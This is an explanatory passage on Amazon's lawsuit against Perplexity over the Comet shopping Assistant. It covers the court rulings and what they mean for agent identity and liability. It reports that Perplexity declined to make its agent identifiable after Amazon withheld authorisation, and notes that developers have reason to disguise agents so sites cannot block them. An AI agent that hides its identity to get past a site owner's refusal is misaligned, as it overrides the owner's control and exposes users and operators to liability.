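Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, is about this problem. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an Assistant that can shop on Amazon for a user. According to the appeal court's opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that, before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify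 itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop its Assistant from making purchases on Amazon while the case continued (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals vacated that order. It held that when a user directs the agent, the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its computer-fraud claims.

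The Software & Information Industry Association filed a brief supporting Amazon's request for a rehearing, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The association argued that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant and left it unclear when an operator is responsible for its agent's actions. This is a serious objection because Perplexity's servers determine the clicks that carry out the user's task. If the Assistant buys the wrong item, the user's instruction is only part of the cause.

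The appeals court nevertheless left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 21 September that Amazon had amended its complaint and accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. Amazon had also blocked Meta's AI, Muse, from its store.

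The August ruling doesn't give firms a general right to send an AI into other companies' websites. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* notes that the court limited the ruling to the facts then before it and set no broader rule on agents or on liability under other laws. A portal's terms may still forbid automated use, and its owner could then close the firm's account or sue for breach of contract. The ruling may also increase the risk for customers, because the court treated the user as the one who accessed the site.

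The dispute also shows why advice on agent identity is hard to follow on the open web. IMDA and the cybersecurity agencies want every agent to be identifiable, but a site can block an agent that identifies itself, so its developer has a reason to make it look like an ordinary visitor. The advice is easier to follow with a regular supplier, because a firm can ask for written permission and a separate, restricted account for the AI.
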